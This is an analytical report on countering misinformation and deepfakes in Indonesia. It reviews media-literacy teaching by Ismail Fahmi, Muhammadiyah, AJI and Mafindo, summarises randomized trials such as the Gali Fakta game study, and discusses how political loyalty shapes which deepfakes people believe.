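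A video can mix real and false material. In August 2025, for example, a video spread in which Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. She called it a hoax and a deepfake, but also said that someone had made it by splicing together clips from her August 7 speech, according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025). Her ministry also told Antara it was both a deepfake and an edited excerpt.

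The two descriptions require different tests. A tool that looks for AI-generated images may miss a video made by cutting and rejoining genuine footage, because every frame is real. Comparing the video with the full speech would expose either kind of fake.

It would also show what the minister did say about budget allocations for teachers and lecturers. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* points out that neither she nor the ministry denied her other remarks. Someone who heard only the word "deepfake" might have concluded that she had not raised the matter. The denial was accurate about one sentence, but people could still fairly criticize the rest of the speech.

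Ahead of demonstrations planned for August, Aris Marsudiyanto, head of the government agency Bappisus, warned the public that deepfakes might incite unrest, according to OECD's *Indonesian Official Warns of AI-Driven Deepfake Misinformation Ahead of August Demonstrations*. The warning was reasonable, but it could also have led people to doubt genuine footage of anything that went wrong at the protests. It would have been more useful with advice on how to confirm a real recording, such as looking for film of the same moment from another angle.

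Even a head of government can struggle to prove that a recording is real. In March 2026, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video to counter rumors that he had died. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the episode showed that the risk "cuts both ways", according to the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," he said. Most people will have to save the full procedure for the few clips they intend to share or act on.

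A claim that a recording is fake also needs evidence. A politician who says that someone altered her speech can usually point to the full version or to reporters who were in the room. If she offers neither, a viewer has no good reason to believe her over the recording, though he may not have enough evidence to trust the recording either. In that case the clip is unverified, and he can decline to share it without calling it fake.

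## How the skills are taught and whether the teaching works

Fahmi teaches mainly by sharing his data and giving talks. Accounts of this work describe what he offered but do not measure what anyone learned, so evidence on whether such teaching works has to come from trials of other people's courses and games, including several trials in Indonesia.

### Fahmi's own teaching

Drone Emprit Academic, Fahmi's free data service, is probably the most lasting thing he has built for learners. Insani's master's thesis on the 2019 hoaxes shows what a student can do with Drone Emprit's software. But most learners are not graduate students with supervisors, and access to data does not by itself teach anyone to read a network map.

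His talks reach people without that training. Muhammadiyah's Institute of Wisdom and Public Policy hosted the September 2021 seminar on buzzers online. The July 2023 webinar on AI in election campaigns drew 95 participants, according to ISEAS, and the PWMU.CO event a month later drew about 400. In the webinar's question session, he predicted that presidential candidates would use TikTok in the 2024 race. He wanted that use regulated and some assurance that what people posted was credible. ISEAS's *Different Frontiers of Social Media War in Indonesia Elections*, the announcement for a later webinar, lists TikTok's influence on voters among its subjects. The reports of these events give attendance at most, which does not show whether participants can now spot a buzzer.

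Educators and newsrooms would find little in Fahmi's talks to teach from. Rahmawati's report of the 2021 seminar contains no advice on how to teach the public about buzzers' strategies. Fahmi's most specific advice to a civil society organization was that Muhammadiyah should use AI in its preaching, which is more about adopting the technology than guarding against it. His offer of free data to journalists suggests he thinks newsrooms should analyze campaigns themselves as well as asking him for his conclusions, though that is an inference from what he built.

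Khoirunnisa, the other speaker in July 2023, wanted civil society groups to work with the government and platforms to detect, analyze and expose disinformation. She argued for warning voters early because official debunking in 2019 had proved ineffective once hoaxes were circulating.

### Training people who will teach others

Muhammadiyah has tried to reach more people by training "pandu digital", or digital guides, who then help others. It held a seminar and workshop for this purpose with the communications ministry in Jakarta on August 26, 2023 (PWMU.CO, 2023). Most of the audience were officials, including heads of Muhammadiyah councils and universities. Muchlas, who chairs the organization's council for libraries, information and digitalization, said Muhammadiyah had too few trainers to reach its 171 higher education institutions, thousands of junior high schools and more than 20,000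 preschools and kindergartens. Fahmi was vice chair of the council at the time, but the report does not mention him, so it is unknown what part, if any, he had in the training.

The ministry's representative, Bambang Tri Santoso, described the guides as facilitators for schools, tourism, small businesses, farmers, fishers and villages. He listed four subjects: digital skills, safety, culture and ethics. He had also lectured at a similar event that June for 160 communication students at a Muhammadiyah university in Riau. That event included a workshop on AI for communication and created a group of new guides, according to Suara Muhammadiyah's *Bersama Fikom Umri Dirjen Aptika Kominfo RI Edukasi Literasi Digital* (2023).

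This approach can reach far more people than Fahmi could by giving talks, but a guide may pass on only part of what she learned, and the teacher she trains may pass on less. The partnership with a ministry could also make some lessons awkward, since many of the networks learners should recognize have promoted the government.

AJI, the journalists' alliance, taught a narrower audience in more depth. In February 2025 it trained academics to teach AI literacy, and the next month it published a 185-page follow-up book, mainly for communication lecturers. The book covers how people use AI to produce and spread false content, how to examine text, audio, photos and video, and how to trace the owners of fake websites through their advertising accounts. It ends with a model curriculum. It also includes a test for students to take before and after the lessons, which gives lecturers a rough way to see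 whether students have improved.

Mafindo's volunteers include teachers, government employees, farmers and entrepreneurs, according to Meedan's *A network of community fact-checkers*. Harry Sufehmi started the group in 2014 as a Facebook forum, after watching friends and relatives argue over false stories about that year's election. By 2023 it had nine core staff, thousands of volunteers and a forum of 98,000 members, according to Nieman Lab's *This citizen-run organization is teaching thousands of Indonesians to fact-check* (2023). Mafindo runs a WhatsApp chatbot for checking claims and has made a 22-minute comedy about a grandmother-to-be who tries to get her husband vaccinated. In 2019 it held workshops for housewives after police arrested a few women for sharing fake news. Unlike the digital guides program, it takes no government money.

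Mafindo has put more of its effort into prebunking, or preparing people for false stories before they meet them. "With debunking, it's like the house is already on fire," Sufehmi told Nieman Lab. During the pandemic, the group learned that people would not listen to warnings about misinformation alone, so its volunteers began collecting food, medicine and donations. They found that people were willing to talk about hoaxes in the casual conversations that followed. This account of how trust develops is plausible, but it comes from the organization itself and has no comparison group.

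### Trials in Indonesia

*Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021) reports on an early test in Indonesia. Among users who visited a media literacy website and engaged with its lessons, 58.3 percent correctly identified false headlines, compared with 42.4 percent of a control group. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who choose to work through lessons may already be more careful than people who don't. The lessons might therefore not account for the whole gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers described the study as small and limited.

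Ford, Yankoski and colleagues (2023) tested short videos made for Indonesian social media users in a study with 656 participants, *Online media literacy intervention in Indonesia reduces misinformation sharing intention*. Participants who took the video lessons were 64 percent more likely than the control group to reduce their intention to share false headlines. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how large the practical benefit was. A rise from 10 to 16.4 percent of participants and a rise from 50 to 82 percent would both be increases of 64 percent.

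The most informative trial tested Gali Fakta ("dig up the facts"), a free game that takes about five minutes and looks like a WhatsApp group chat. The player tries to protect fictional relatives from hoaxes about health, news or money. In one exchange, a character passes on a request for money from a favorite musician, and the player must notice that the account has no verification mark. A wrong answer brings up an explanation. Other lessons cover unreliable sources, filter bubbles and confirmation bias (the habit of accepting whatever fits one's existing views). Such games draw on inoculation theory, which holds that a small, controlled dose of misinformation builds resistance to misinformation encountered in real life.

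Facciani, Apriliawati and Weninger (2024), in *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information*, randomly assigned 1,006 Indonesians to play either Gali Fakta or Tetris. Participants then read seven true and seven false headlines from Indonesian social media and rated, on five-point scales, how accurate each one was and how likely they were to share it. On average, the Gali Fakta players rated false headlines about 0.2 points less accurate than the Tetris players did, and were about 0.2 points less willing to share them. The same average difference would result if one in five players lowered each of these ratings by one point and the rest changed nothing.

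Ratings of true headlines did not change significantly, though trust in real news could still have fallen slightly. The gap between ratings of true and false headlines also widened, which is better evidence that players had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

The trial has limits that matter for Indonesia. About four in five participants lived in cities, three-quarters had been through higher education, and all were comfortable enough online to join a survey panel. The test used only text headlines, so it cannot show whether players would handle deepfakes better. It also measured what people said they would share, and only right after the game. The researchers had helped develop the game, and two of them had also worked on the video study, so the two results are not fully independent.

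In *Examining the Impacts of a Gamified Media Literacy Intervention in Indonesia*, Becker, Williams and Hassan (2025) followed 504 adults who used a WhatsApp-style program on the same three topics. Two weeks afterward, participants were still more motivated to detect false information than at the start, and still more likely to see doing so as normal. Their confidence that they could do it had risen at first but had returned to its original level. People who are more motivated may check more even without added confidence, but self-reports are not enough to tell whether they check well. Facciani and colleagues found no change in how players rated their own media literacy, even though the players had become better at judging headlines.

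Results from elsewhere in Asia are mixed. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) describes an earlier Indian study in which in-person lessons on using a fact-checking website and reverse image search had no significant effect on people's ability to identify misinformation. Those are two of the most commonly recommended skills. The paper's researchers ran their own randomized experiment in Pakistan and concluded that personalized feedback and guidance worked better and lasted longer where digital literacy was low. Facciani and colleagues report that a game made for India also failed to improve players' judgment. Its designers suggested working with local researchers in future, which the Gali Fakta team did.

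There is also some evidence on the alternative, which is to tell people what is false. *Tackling Misinformation in Indonesia* found that people with higher media literacy had more favorable attitudes toward fact-checking, but seeing fact-checks did not significantly improve their discernment or their sharing behavior. Fahmi's case rests partly on publishing verdicts, and this result is a reason to doubt that they are enough.

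### How to judge a course

A school choosing a course should ask whether students who take it still believe true items, and whether they do as well weeks later as they did right after the course.

| Test | False posts rejected | True posts accepted | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes before the course | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Class A just after | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Class B just after | 15 | 16 | 31 |
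| Class B six weeks later | 13 | 16 | 29 |

Class A now rejects more posts of both kinds, including six true ones it used to accept, so its total score has not changed. A test that used only false posts would still put it ahead of class B. Class B did learn something, but two-thirds of its gain was gone after six weeks. A school might therefore decide that a short monthly refresher would be more useful than one long workshop.

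A control group is also needed, because scores can rise even without better teaching if a hoax from the test appears on the evening news. This need not cost much. Muhammadiyah cannot send guides to thousands of schools at once, so it could choose by lot which schools get them first and give the same test to those still waiting. AJI's before-and-after test could serve a similar purpose if lecturers added true items and repeated the test a month or two later, using different examples each time.

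The headline trials did not test whether people could tell a coordinated campaign from a real movement, which is Fahmi's main subject. A fair test of that skill would show learners examples of both, with posting times and account histories, and deduct marks for calling sincere protesters buzzers. Without that penalty, a course that taught people to dismiss every hashtag they dislike could still report excellent results.

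### Loyalty and emotion

A person can have all these skills and not use them on a story she wants to believe. If political loyalty decides what people accept, better training in checking stories may make little difference in an election.

Muhtadi and Wihardja's *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024) provides the best Indonesian evidence for this objection. Interviewers visited voters across 34 provinces in November 2023 and again in February 2024, and 1,919 people took part both times. In the second round, the interviewers played everyone two deepfakes from the campaign. The deepfake of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan convinced 17.6 percent, and the one of Prabowo speaking Arabic convinced 28.2 percent.

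The more inclined people had been in November to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe the scolding was real. Supporters of Prabowo's two rivals also tended to doubt that he had spoken Arabic, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers measured these preferences before the campaign officially began, so videos seen during the campaign could not have caused them.

Anies's supporters were right about the recording, but they may have been right out of loyalty, which could also lead them to reject a genuine recording that made him look bad. Both videos in the survey were fake, so the deepfake questions cannot distinguish loyalty from skill at spotting fakes. Loyalty may also have affected answers to another question, about the claim that nepotism had influenced the court ruling that allowed Gibran, the president's son, to run for vice president. The researchers classed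 this claim as propaganda that was not necessarily false. People inclined to vote for Prabowo and Gibran were less likely to believe it, and people inclined to vote for Anies were more likely to.

In February 2026, Universitas Gadjah Mada's Center for Digital Society helped organize a discussion of a national roadmap against disinformation. Neil Tobing of Mastel, an Indonesian telematics association, said there that disinformation does not target only people with low literacy, because "it often appeals to emotions, identity, and the psychology of social groups", the university reported. Rasidi (2024), in *Taksa*, goes further and objects that an emphasis on individual vigilance has led Indonesians to blame poor education and older people for the problem. The article introduces a game about disinformation, so Rasidi seems to object to what such games usually teach rather than to the games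 themselves.

The same survey also gives defenders of literacy teaching some evidence. People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either deepfake than people who had not completed primary school, even after the researchers allowed for income, age and voting preference. This supports education in general more than any particular course, since years of schooling are very different from a five-minute game. But it suggests that skill has some effect on what people believe, even if political loyalty matters too.

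They can also point out that the Gali Fakta result held when the researchers controlled for political ideology. This offers limited support because the headlines concerned climate change, COVID-19 and nonpolitical matters such as saving money, so nobody had to reject a flattering story about a favorite candidate. Facciani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the game would override social or political motives for sharing. Their result applies more directly to health rumors and financial scams, where party loyalty often matters less, and a course that protected people only from those would still be worth having.

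A better response may be to accept that belief is partly social and teach accordingly. Gali Fakta gives players the task of protecting their families, and Mafindo's volunteers talk to people who already have reasons to trust them. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the sense that checking is normal was among the effects that lasted two weeks. If people forward stories mainly to keep their group together, making it normal for the group to question forwarded messages might do more good than teaching one member to run an image search.

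Tobing also still sees value in digital literacy. Strengthening it is one of the roadmap's five parts, alongside fact-checking, better governance, cooperation between sectors, and research. In *When fighting disinformation risks silencing the press*, Tobing (2026) lists gaps in literacy among the conditions that let false material spread during the unrest of August 2025, and he warns that enforcement alone tends to address only symptoms. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, Mafindo's chair, said at the roadmap discussion that fact-checking was not enough because hoaxes travel faster than corrections, and he recommended prebunking as a kind of vaccination.

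A trial could measure how well training counteracts loyalty to a candidate. Researchers would recruit committed supporters of rival candidates, train a randomly chosen half of each group, and then show everyone true and false stories that flatter or damage each candidate. If the training works, the trained supporters should become better at rejecting false praise and accepting true criticism of their own candidate, and both improvements should still be present a month later.
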